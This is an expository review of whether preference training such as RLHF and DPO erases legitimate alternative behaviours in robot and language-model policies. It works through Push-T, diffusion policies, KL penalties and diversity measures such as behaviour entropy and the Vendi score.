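# Does preference training erase legitimate alternative ways of acting?

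## Policies, modes and preference training

Preference training adjusts an AI system that has already learned to do a task. People compare pairs of its outputs and mark the one they prefer, and developers then train the system to produce more outputs like the preferred ones. Developers use the method on chatbots and image generators, and researchers have tried it on robots. The system has usually learned the task by copying human examples. These examples vary because people do the same job in different ways, several of which may be good. Researchers often worry that preference training leaves the system with only one of these ways.

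The simplest example is a robotics task called Push-T, in which a robot that can touch a T-shaped block at only one point has to push it across a table onto a T-shaped outline. The block starts at the wrong angle, and the robot can succeed by turning it either clockwise or anticlockwise. The task dates from 2021 and has become an iconic test of learning from human demonstrations, according to Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026), in *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*. It is no longer a hard problem. Xie and colleagues had an AI coding agent write a program for it without any demonstrations. Given exact positions, the program succeeded in all 200 test runs, and a version working from camera images succeeded in 97.2%. A publicly released policy that had learned from 200 human demonstrations succeeded in 62.5%. Push-T is still a useful illustration because it is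 easy to see that both ways of turning the block work.

Language is a harder case. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has been offered a good job in another city, but her ageing parents live nearby and she cannot decide whether to go. One thoughtful adviser would start from what she owes her parents and look for a way to stay. Another would start from her own prospects and look for a way to care for them from a distance. Neither is making a mistake, and nobody can check afterwards who was right by comparing the result with an outline on a table.

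### Policies and modes

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action or response a probability in a given situation. Lambert (2025) uses a thermostat as an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on preference training. The situation is the room's temperature, the possible actions are heater on and heater off, and one policy is to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. That policy gives each action a probability of either 0 or 1. Most policies in robotics and language also use probabilities in between. For the Push-T robot, the situation is what the camera shows, and the action is the next short stretch of movement. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's message, and the action is the whole reply.

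A mode is a distinct way of acting or answering that a policy gives substantial probability. If the robot turns the block clockwise in half its runs and anticlockwise in the other half, its policy has two modes in that situation. A policy with more than one mode in the same situation is multimodal. Below, "multimodal" always has this statistical meaning of several peaks of probability, not the more familiar AI meaning of handling text and images together.

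The textbook definition of a mode is a local maximum, or peak, of the probability density. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, note that this definition is impractical for modern robot policies because their densities can't be written in closed form. Single movements can also mislead. A robot arm with more joints than it needs can bend in many ways while its hand traces nearly the same path, so varied joint movements may amount to one behaviour. Longhini and colleagues therefore look at whole runs, and count as a mode a strategy that stays coherent from beginning to end.

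The same caution applies to text, where a thousand wordings of "stay near your parents" are one piece of advice. What counts as distinct also depends on what is being studied. Lambert prints two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One is blunt (practise, sleep, stop overthinking it), while the other starts with sympathy, followed by suggestions of a practice run and some rest. These would count as two modes in a study of tone but might well count as one in a study of advice, since both recommend practice and rest.

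A policy can also be multimodal in one situation and not in another, even within a single task. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on a method for learning from demonstrations, varied the robot's starting point along the top edge of the T. Near the corners most demonstrators had pushed in a consistent direction, while near the centre they had split between left and right. A robot that always goes the same way from a corner hasn't lost a mode, so a test for missing modes has to start from places where the demonstrators differed.

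### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning trains a policy on recorded demonstrations of a task. In the simplest version, a neural network learns to predict the demonstrators' movement from each view of the table. A network that minimises its average squared error will predict something close to the average movement, which is a problem when demonstrators do the task in different ways. If half of them went left around a block and half went right, the average path runs straight into the block.

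A diffusion policy is a way round this, borrowed from image generators. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, train it by taking a demonstrated sequence of movements, adding random noise to it, and having the network estimate the noise from the spoiled sequence and the camera's view. To act, the robot's computer runs the process backwards. It begins with a sequence of pure noise and repeats one step:

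$$A^{k-1}=\alpha\left(A^{k}-\gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O,A^{k},k)+\text{fresh noise}\right)$$

Here $A^k$ is the sequence of movements with $k$ rounds of cleaning left, $O$ is what the camera shows, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are numbers that set the size of each correction. After the last round, the noise is a plausible sequence of movements. The robot carries out part of it, looks again, and starts over. On a physical robot, Chi and colleagues needed ten rounds, which took about a tenth of a second.

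The starting noise is what lets such a policy have more than one mode. One can picture the possible movements as a landscape in which each good way of acting is a valley and each round of cleaning is a step downhill. A random starting point lies nearer to one valley than to another, and the fresh noise along the way can still tip the path over a ridge. In a Push-T position from which the robot could go round the block on either side, Chi and colleagues found that their policy chose left and right about equally often and then kept to its choice for the whole run. Two older methods leaned towards one side, and a third wavered between the sides within a single run. A single run of a multimodal policy therefore looks just like a run of a policy with one mode, and only repeated runs from the same position can tell them apart. (Diffusion policies do not always keep every mode of their demonstrators,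 which matters for any later claim that fine-tuning removed one.)

Language models also begin by imitation, on a far larger scale. They learn to continue human text and then to copy example replies to users' requests. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the people who wrote the text had varied goals, priorities and levels of skill, not all of which are worth copying. For example, a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers to questions about it. By the definition above, that false answer is a mode, and preference training is partly meant to remove it.

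### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training is appealing largely because judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one. Its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a policy trained by imitation, called the reference policy. For many prompts, developers draw two responses from that policy and ask a person to choose between them. They then fit a reward model to these choices. This is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people prefer.

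The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad\text{where }\Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If they are equal, the judge is as likely to choose one response as the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of choosing the response with the higher reward, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Developers start with the choices people made and adjust the reward model until it makes those choices probable. If six judges in ten prefer the clockwise push, the fitted gap is about 0.4. The gap is the same whether every judge slightly favours clockwise or six are sure of it and four are sure of the opposite.

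The last step of RLHF changes the policy so that its responses earn more reward, while a penalty holds it close to where it began. In one line, developers look for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\max_\pi$ means that the search is for the policy with the highest value of everything to the right.
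- $x$ is a situation or prompt, drawn from a collection $D$; $y$ is a response, drawn from the policy itself.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws, so the term with $r(x,y)$ is the average reward that the policy earns.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which stays fixed.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy; the objective averages it over prompts too.
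- $\beta$ is the penalty weight. A large $\beta$ ties the policy tightly to its starting point, and a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation of the reward.

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

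Suppose the reference policy turns the block clockwise half the time and anticlockwise half the time. A new policy that does the same has a divergence of 0. One that goes clockwise 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.37, and one that always goes clockwise has a divergence of about 0.69. A policy that put half its probability on a movement with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy would have a divergence above 6. The penalty is therefore much larger for adopting behaviour that was nearly absent before than for dropping one of two equally common behaviours.

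Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity by preventing mode collapse, in which nearly all probability concentrates on one mode or a few. The block example is a reason not to assume that the penalty preserves diversity.

The whole procedure works on Push-T as well as on text. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) started with a diffusion policy for the task and trained it to keep the robot's fingertip out of one corner of the table. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to a human annotator's comparisons of 1,024 pairs of states, then fine-tuned the policy using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The robot learned to go around the corner, but its success rate fell from 98% to 90% and its average run grew from 58 steps to 120. A heavy penalty left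 the policy almost unchanged, while a light one made it much worse at placing the block, because the learned reward covered only the corner and not the original task. The paper measured success, run length and entries into the corner, which do not show whether the robot still had more than one way of turning the block.

### The direct version

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known formula, and one can turn that formula round to express the reward through the policy. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, that is, $\beta$ times the logarithm of how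 much more probable the response has become since the start. The leftover term cancels, because Bradley-Terry uses only differences. What remains is a quantity to minimise, averaged over all comparisons:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the response the judge chose, $y_r$ is the one the judge rejected, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, whereas RLHF keeps drawing new responses from the changing policy and scoring them.

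### The question

Suppose most judges prefer the clockwise push, or the advice to take the job. Their choices show which option they like better, but not whether the other is acceptable, because nobody asked them that. Yet the training signal is the same as for the popular misconception, where training should eliminate the less preferred answer.

Suppose a reference policy trained by imitation gives substantial probability to two or more good ways of acting. After preference training, does the policy still give substantial probability to each of them, or does one now have nearly all the probability?

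Answering this question requires comparing the same policy before and after preference training. A finished chatbot that gives everyone the same advice is weak evidence on its own, because by 2026 preference training is only one of several stages. Lambert describes commercial models that go through many rounds of training, including imitation of example replies and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and some developers train a set of specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Any of these stages might have narrowed the range of the model's advice, and the advice to stay near one's parents might have been rare before preference training began.

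## What makes an alternative legitimate, and what counts as erasing it

A policy that acts in fewer ways after preference training may have lost something valuable, but it may also simply have improved. A fall in diversity can remove any of the following:

- Errors. A Push-T robot that no longer shoves the block off the table has a narrower range of results, which was the purpose of training it.
- Meaningless variation in wording or motion, such as small wobbles of the arm along the same path, or new phrasings of the same advice.
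- Equally good methods, such as turning the block clockwise or anticlockwise.
- Answers that rest on different reasonable values, such as the advice to stay near one's parents and the advice to take the job.

Only the equally good methods and the value-based answers are legitimate alternatives. A single figure for diversity mixes all four, and it can even move the wrong way. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. When they asked for stories, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the original model to 0.80 in one of the finished models, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by wording alone, the stories would have seemed to become more diverse. On tasks with checkable answers, they also estimated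 how much of the lost diversity was errors.

### How much sameness a task calls for

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that the right amount of sameness in a model's answers depends on the task. They sort tasks into eight categories and define, for each one, which differences between answers matter to the user.

| Task | Example | Difference that matters |
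|---|---|---|
| Question with one correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Question with several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | Another option |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Another method, with the same answer |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another approach |
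| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other creative elements, such as theme or genre |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Another view |

Their experiments show what goes wrong when developers ignore these distinctions. On questions with one correct answer, increasing the randomness of sampling or making a general request for diverse responses produced about two different answers on average, at least one of which had to be wrong. On mathematics problems, the general request did not produce different methods, but a request that named different problem-solving strategies produced two or three.

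Jain and colleagues also asked 22 people whether pairs of responses differed in a meaningful way. Half saw the definition for the task and half did not, and the two groups largely agreed. The verdicts of AI judges given the definitions correlated closely with those of the people who hadn't seen them (0.90 to 0.94), while a measure based on vocabulary correlated much less (0.63). The study was small, with five prompts per category and no mathematics, but it supports the claim that one generic measure will misjudge some tasks. The categories don't settle which answers are acceptable, since "another view" on whether to leave one's parents could be cruel or foolish.

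### Four hard cases

A slower but safer route is hard to classify because it is worse in one respect and better in another. In *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) built D3IL, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot arm has to reach a finish line without touching any of six obstacles, and there are 24 ways through. Longhini and colleagues fine-tuned policies on a version of this task and suspect that differences in length pushed the policies towards the shorter routes. Discounting can have this effect, since reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. If each step of delay shrinks a reward by 1%, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.22 after 150. If the longer route kept the arm well away from a person's hand, training would have traded safety for speed without anyone choosing to. The longer route is legitimate wherever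 the extra seconds don't matter, which is the case in most settings but perhaps not in an emergency.

A left-handed grasp of a cup works as well as a right-handed one, but it may be rare in the demonstrations because most people are right-handed. An annotator comparing two videos might also find it slightly awkward to watch. Neither fact affects whether the robot holds the cup securely, and the left-handed grasp may be the only good one when a wall stands to the right of the cup. In this case, one can ignore the grasp's popularity and test whether it works.

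No such check exists for a minority moral view. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a reason not to use popularity instead. It predicts that if most annotators fail to notice some kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a system that learns from their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. But a view isn't reasonable just because few people hold it. Someone might tell the woman with the job offer that daughters, unlike sons, must give up their careers for their parents, and many people would be glad if a chatbot never said this. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty about any plan to have models offer a range of reasonable views, since it is unclear what counts as reasonable and for whom.

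Training should remove a dangerous shortcut even if it works. A delivery robot that cuts across a busy road delivers its parcel sooner, but the people on the road have not agreed to the risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) advises developers to limit how much risk users can have their AI agents take, because reckless use can harm both the users and society. Such limits also protect developers from legal liability and damage to their reputations, so developers have a motive to make them stricter than safety requires. A user who risks only her own money has a better case for keeping the risky option than one who endangers passers-by.

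### Who decides

Which alternatives count as legitimate in these cases depends on who sets the standard. Jia and colleagues, who designed D3IL, listed the behaviours for each task in advance, treated each as a legitimate solution, and collected roughly equal numbers of demonstrations of each. Their standard is clear and easy to check, and it seems good enough for pushing or sorting blocks. Task success can't settle the other cases as easily, because the dangerous shortcut passes any test that leaves out safety, and the question about the job offer has no test of success.

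One could instead trust the demonstrators. If competent people do a task a certain way, that is some evidence that the way is acceptable. However, some common habits are mistakes, and a method's absence from the demonstrations is not evidence that it is bad.

The user has a strong claim when she will live with the consequences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* says that when options are hard to compare, a good assistant would help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. By that standard, a chatbot should be able to present the case for staying and the case for going. The user's claim is weaker when the consequences fall on other people, and the paper allows that an assistant might refuse a request to harm them.

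That leaves the affected public, whose members disagree with one another. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies this to the competing claims of users, developers and society. It favours principles reached through fair public deliberation and allows them to vary somewhat with local customs.

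*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* connects this idea to preference training. Annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would want for themselves, so their choices are evidence about a standard, not the standard itself. The paper proposes standards that fit the system's role. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up this idea and adds that developers should justify these standards through fair deliberation among the people with a stake in them.

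LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that deliberation will not end the dispute. Developers, users, regulators and affected communities want different things. A system can transparently do exactly what its designers intended and still serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix concludes that institutions will have to keep managing these conflicts and give affected communities ways to contest decisions. A public process can also reproduce the majority's view. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests possible remedies, including choosing annotators from the people most exposed to a harm and sometimes giving a group a veto, as copyright holders might have over the copying of their stories.

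Research on language models faces the practical problem of how to compile a list of legitimate views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that the result depends on who proposed the views, who judged them relevant or defensible, and how the researchers handled disagreement among those judges. A claim that training erased a reasonable view is therefore no more reliable than the list behind it.

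### Four degrees of erasure

A mode can also be more or less thoroughly gone. From mildest to most severe, the degrees are:

1. Less frequent: the policy still shows the alternative without being asked, but less often than before.
2. Absent by default: a user who specifies nothing practically never gets the alternative, but a user who asks for it does. This is default collapse.
3. Not obtainable on request: the policy fails to produce the alternative even when the user asks for it clearly.
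4. Not recoverable without retraining: nothing brings the alternative back short of changing the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Telling a rare alternative from an absent one takes many samples. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt, a reasonable number for measuring overall diversity. But an answer with a probability of 10% will be missing from 16 draws about 19% of the time, and one with a probability of 1% about 85% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing the 1% answer at least once requires 299 draws.

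Jain and colleagues found a clear case of alternatives being absent by default when they asked several models for a metaphor involving time. Under ordinary sampling, the models kept comparing time to a river. When asked for different creative elements, the same models produced quite different comparisons. The alternatives were still available, but a user who wanted a fresh metaphor might not have known to ask in that way.

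A model asked for the view of a religious minority may give a stereotype of it, so a changed answer is not enough to show that the request worked. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend comparing the model's answers with independent evidence of what members of the group think, and checking that the answers do not differ on questions where groups agree.

A robot that takes no spoken instructions can still have modes that a developer can reach. Longhini and colleagues left a diffusion policy's weights unchanged and trained a second network to choose the random noise from which the policy builds each movement. Different settings of the second network produced distinct, consistent routes. A route recoverable this way hasn't reached the fourth degree, even if the robot's user can't select it.

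The evidence for the fourth degree in language models is less direct. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the written reasoning that some Olmo models produce before answering, and found that this did not restore the lost diversity, apart from small gains on two tasks. They conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. This conclusion goes further than their experiment, which tested only one such change, and Jain and colleagues did restore variety in other models through prompts. Further training on examples from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that an earlier stage had removed. But new examples can also teach a model answers from scratch, so this recovery does not show that the old answers were still in the model.

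### Measuring what is left

Suppose a robot starts from position A in half its runs and from position B in the other half, and can go round a block on the left or the right. If researchers know the possible behaviours, they can use the behaviour entropy that Jia and colleagues define:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_{b}\pi(b)\log_m \pi(b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of known behaviours and $\pi(b)$ is the share of runs in which the policy shows behaviour $b$. Because the logarithm has base $m$, the result ranges from 0, when the policy always shows the same behaviour, to 1, when it shows all $m$ behaviours equally often.

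Now take a policy that always goes left from A and always goes right from B. Half of all its runs go left, so its entropy is

$$-\left(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12+\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12\right)=1$$

This is the highest possible value, yet someone who places the robot at A will never see it go right. Jia and colleagues deal with this by computing the entropy separately for each starting state and taking the average:

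$$H(\pi\mid s_0)=-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s_0}\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid s_0)\log_m \pi(b\mid s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is a starting state and $S$ is how many of them the researchers tested. From A, the probabilities are 1 and 0, which give an entropy of 0 (the convention is that $0\log 0=0$). The same is true from B, so the conditional entropy is 0.

Neither kind of entropy depends on whether the robot succeeds. Longhini and colleagues add two measures that do. If $SR_i$ is the success rate in mode $i$, they are

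$$SR_M=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}SR_i,\qquad mc@\tau=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{SR_i\ge\tau\}$$

The first is success averaged over modes, counting any mode the policy never uses as 0. The second is mode coverage, the share of modes with a success rate of at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is set at 80%. The table compares five invented policies. Its last column is the Vendi score, explained below, computed here by treating runs on the same side as identical and runs on different sides as completely different.

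| Policy | Entropy | Entropy given the start | Overall success | Success averaged over modes | Modes covered | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right equally often from both starts | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 | 2.0 |
| Always left from A, always right from B | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 | 2.0 |
| Left in 90% of runs from both starts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 | 1.4 |
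| Equally often, but only 60% success on the right | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 of 2 | 2.0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 1 of 2 | 1.0 |

A policy can have high entropy because it fails in many different ways. In a lifting task, Longhini and colleagues began with a policy whose entropy was 0.97 and whose success rate was 14%. Maximum entropy is also not always the right target. If demonstrators go left 80% of the time, a policy that copies them faithfully has an entropy of only 0.72.

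Success averaged over modes misses changes in frequency, so a policy that goes to the right in one run out of ten scores as well as one that goes to the right in half of them. Mode coverage also misses these changes, and it depends heavily on the threshold. A policy with a 79% success rate in every mode would cover none of them at a threshold of 80%. All of these measures require a list of modes, so a behaviour that researchers left off the list could vanish without affecting the figures.

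The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, needs no such list. The researcher chooses a function that gives each pair of outputs a similarity, with 1 for identical outputs. For $n$ outputs, these similarities form a square table, or matrix, $K$. If $\lambda_1,\ldots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$ (numbers that describe how the matrix's content spreads over independent directions), the score is

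$$VS=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

The result is an effective number of different outputs. Suppose a chatbot gives four replies to the woman with the job offer, two in favour of staying and two in favour of going. If the similarity function treats replies with the same advice as identical and replies with opposite advice as completely different, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, and the score is 2. If it gives opposite advice a similarity of 0.5 because both replies discuss family and work, the eigenvalues become 0.75 and 0.25, and the score falls to about 1.75. If it treats any difference in wording as a complete difference, the score is 4. *VendiRL* (2025) applies the measure to skills learned through reinforcement learning and also leaves the choice of similarity function to the user. The score doesn't measure quality, so Friedman and Dieng recommend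 using it alongside a measure that does.

A simpler and more common choice is mean pairwise distance, the average difference between two outputs:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-k(x_i,x_j)\big)$$

where $k(x_i,x_j)$ is the similarity of outputs $x_i$ and $x_j$. It becomes less sensitive as modes multiply. In a large sample with completely different, equally common modes, going from two modes to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, and going from four to eight raises it only to about 0.88. The Vendi score doubles each time.

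Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures that use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. They varied the number of categories in a dataset, how evenly items were spread among them, and how different the categories were, changing one at a time. No measure responded to just one of the three. A lower Vendi score could therefore mean that one piece of advice has disappeared or become rarer, or that the two pieces of advice have grown more alike. Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance, which did much worse on Wikipedia sentences than on artificial data. Results also varied with the embedding, and an embedding designed to capture style could not measure diversity of meaning.

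For contested questions, researchers may want to know which views survive. If $O_H$ is the set of views that people support or consider defensible and $O_M$ is the set that a model offers, Wu and Bodhwani define

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|},\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

A model that offers three of four supported views, plus two that nobody supports, has a coverage of 75% and a validity of 60%. Neither figure reflects how often each view appears. Total variation distance compares these frequencies by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, while a model gives them probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose.

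If researchers apply these measures only to a policy's unprompted behavior, they can detect alternatives that have become rarer or absent by default. To find out whether the policy can still produce an alternative, they have to ask for it and measure again.

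## Whether imitation-trained policies hold several modes to begin with

Preference training cannot remove a way of acting that the policy never had. Suppose a Push-T robot turns the block clockwise every time after fine-tuning, although half of its demonstrators turned it anticlockwise. The judges may have preferred clockwise, or the robot may already have turned the block clockwise every time before any judge saw it. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that modern imitation methods often don't keep both directions, although many researchers have assumed since 2023 that they do.

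### How regression turns two good actions into a bad one

Imagine a car approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road. Let −1 stand for steering left and +1 for steering right, and suppose that half the recorded drivers did each. A network trained by plain regression gives one number $a$ for this view of the road, and training looks for the number with the smallest average squared error:

$$\tfrac12(a+1)^2+\tfrac12(a-1)^2=a^2+1$$

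The minimum is at $a=0$, which is straight ahead into the obstacle. The error there is 1, while each of the actions the drivers took has an error of 2. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because 0 is the best single prediction by this measure. If 80% of the drivers had gone right, the best prediction would be 0.6, which may or may not clear the obstacle.

Switching from squared to absolute error doesn't solve the problem. When the drivers split evenly, every number between −1 and +1 scores the same. When they split 80 to 20, the best prediction is +1, so the car gets past the obstacle but never takes the minority's route. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on learning to drive from recordings, reports that in practice a regression network may fail in either way, by outputting a poor average or by settling on the dominant action.

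In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested policies on a surgical robot that had learned two ways of grasping tissue. The regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. Another policy lost one of the grasps during training and still succeeded in 85% of its attempts. A robot therefore has to commit to one good action at a time, but it can do a job well without being able to do it in more than one way. Much of the confusion about diffusion policies comes from treating the ability to commit to one action as the same thing as the ability to do a job in several ways.

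### The claim of 2023 and the first measurements

Diffusion policies avoid this averaging. In 2023, Chi and colleagues listed the ability to hold several modes as one of the method's key advantages, and they reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks.

Their direct evidence for several modes was weaker than that figure might suggest. It was mainly the even split on Push-T described earlier, which came from a single policy, their best-performing saved copy. In two other tasks, pushing two blocks into two squares and operating several objects in a kitchen, the robot could do the steps in any order. Chi and colleagues took higher success rates there as a sign that the policy handled the variety in its demonstrations, but a policy that always used the same order could have achieved the same success rates.

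Jia and colleagues published D3IL, a set of simulated tasks, in 2024 to try to measure variety directly. They trained eleven kinds of learner on roughly balanced demonstrations, repeated each training six times, and recorded the success rate and the behaviour entropy, which is 1 when all known behaviours are equally common. Each cell of the table shows the success rate and then the entropy for one of four learners, all built on transformers, the type of network also used in chatbots. The variational autoencoder compresses each demonstration into a short code and learns to rebuild the movement from it, so that a new random code should give a new movement. The clustering learner sorts the demonstrated actions into groups, picks a group, and then adjusts the action.

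| Learner | Avoiding obstacles (24 ways) | Aligning a box (2 ways) | Pushing two blocks (4 ways) | Sorting four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 83.3%, 0 | 83.3%, 0 | 85.5%, 0 | 7.5%, 0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 85.1%, 0.22 | 89.1%, 0.03 | 95.1%, 0.07 | 56.5%, 0.11 |
| Clustering | 74.7%, 0.84 | 64.5%, 0.54 | 72.4%, 0.79 | 1.8%, 0.06 |
| Diffusion | 89.9%, 0.86 | 84.9%, 0.75 | 92.0%, 0.86 | 30.0%, 0.30 |

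Regression has an entropy of 0 by construction, since it always does the same thing from the same start. Diffusion did best overall on the three easier tasks, combining high success with high variety, but it did not copy its demonstrators perfectly. With two behaviours, an entropy of 0.75 could mean either a split of about 79 to 21 from every starting position, or an even split from three quarters of the positions and no variety from the rest. The low figures for sorting are harder to interpret, because a policy that rarely finishes a task has few completed behaviours to count.

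The variational autoencoder had the highest success rate for pushing two blocks but almost no variety. Datres and colleagues suggest that a common training penalty can cause this kind of loss of variety. The penalty keeps the codes close to a fixed random distribution, and a heavy one removes the information about which way the demonstrator went. They calculate that the default penalty in one widely used method is likely to produce a policy with a single mode. However, Jia and colleagues varied the penalty on the box task and found no consistent effect on entropy.

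Diffusion policies were also sensitive to details unrelated to anyone's preferences. With a tenth of the demonstrations for the box task, the entropy of the diffusion learner in the table fell from 0.75 to 0.31, and its success rate fell from 85% to 36%. Fewer rounds of noise removal reduced variety but left the success rate about the same. The format of the robot's commands mattered even more. When Jia and colleagues had the policy output target positions instead of velocities, entropy on the pushing task dropped from 0.86 to 0.48. For another diffusion learner it dropped from 0.87 to 0, which means that learner had lost every alternative before any fine-tuning.

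### Ten policies trained on mirrored demonstrations

Push-T allows a cleaner test because researchers can make the two directions exactly equal. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started the block at 180° from its target, so that neither direction was shorter. They used 206 demonstrations and made half of every training batch the mirror image of the other half, so that clockwise and anticlockwise turns were equally common at every step of training. They trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in the random seed used in training, and ran each one 50 times from the same position.

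On average, the policies went in their favoured direction in 97.6% of runs. Eight of the ten policies went the same way in all 50 of their runs, and the other two accounted for all 12 exceptions among the 500 runs. The favoured direction differed from seed to seed, which suggests that it was determined by chance in training rather than by some hidden advantage of one direction. Fifty runs could miss a second direction that a policy takes a few per cent of the time, but that would still be far from an even split.

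Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the fault lay in the diffusion method itself or in what the network had learned. Removing noise amounts to estimating the clean movement behind a noisy one, and for a known set of demonstrations one can calculate the best estimate without training anything. It is an average of the demonstrated movements, in which those closer to the noisy one count for more. In the steering example, if $x$ is a noisy steering value and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, the best estimate is

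$$D(x,\sigma)=\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2}-e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

When $x=0.5$ and the noise is high ($\sigma=2$), the estimate is 0.12, close to the useless average of 0. At the same $x$ with low noise ($\sigma=0.5$), it is 0.96, which clearly means going right. So averaging early is harmless as long as the estimate later settles clearly on one direction.

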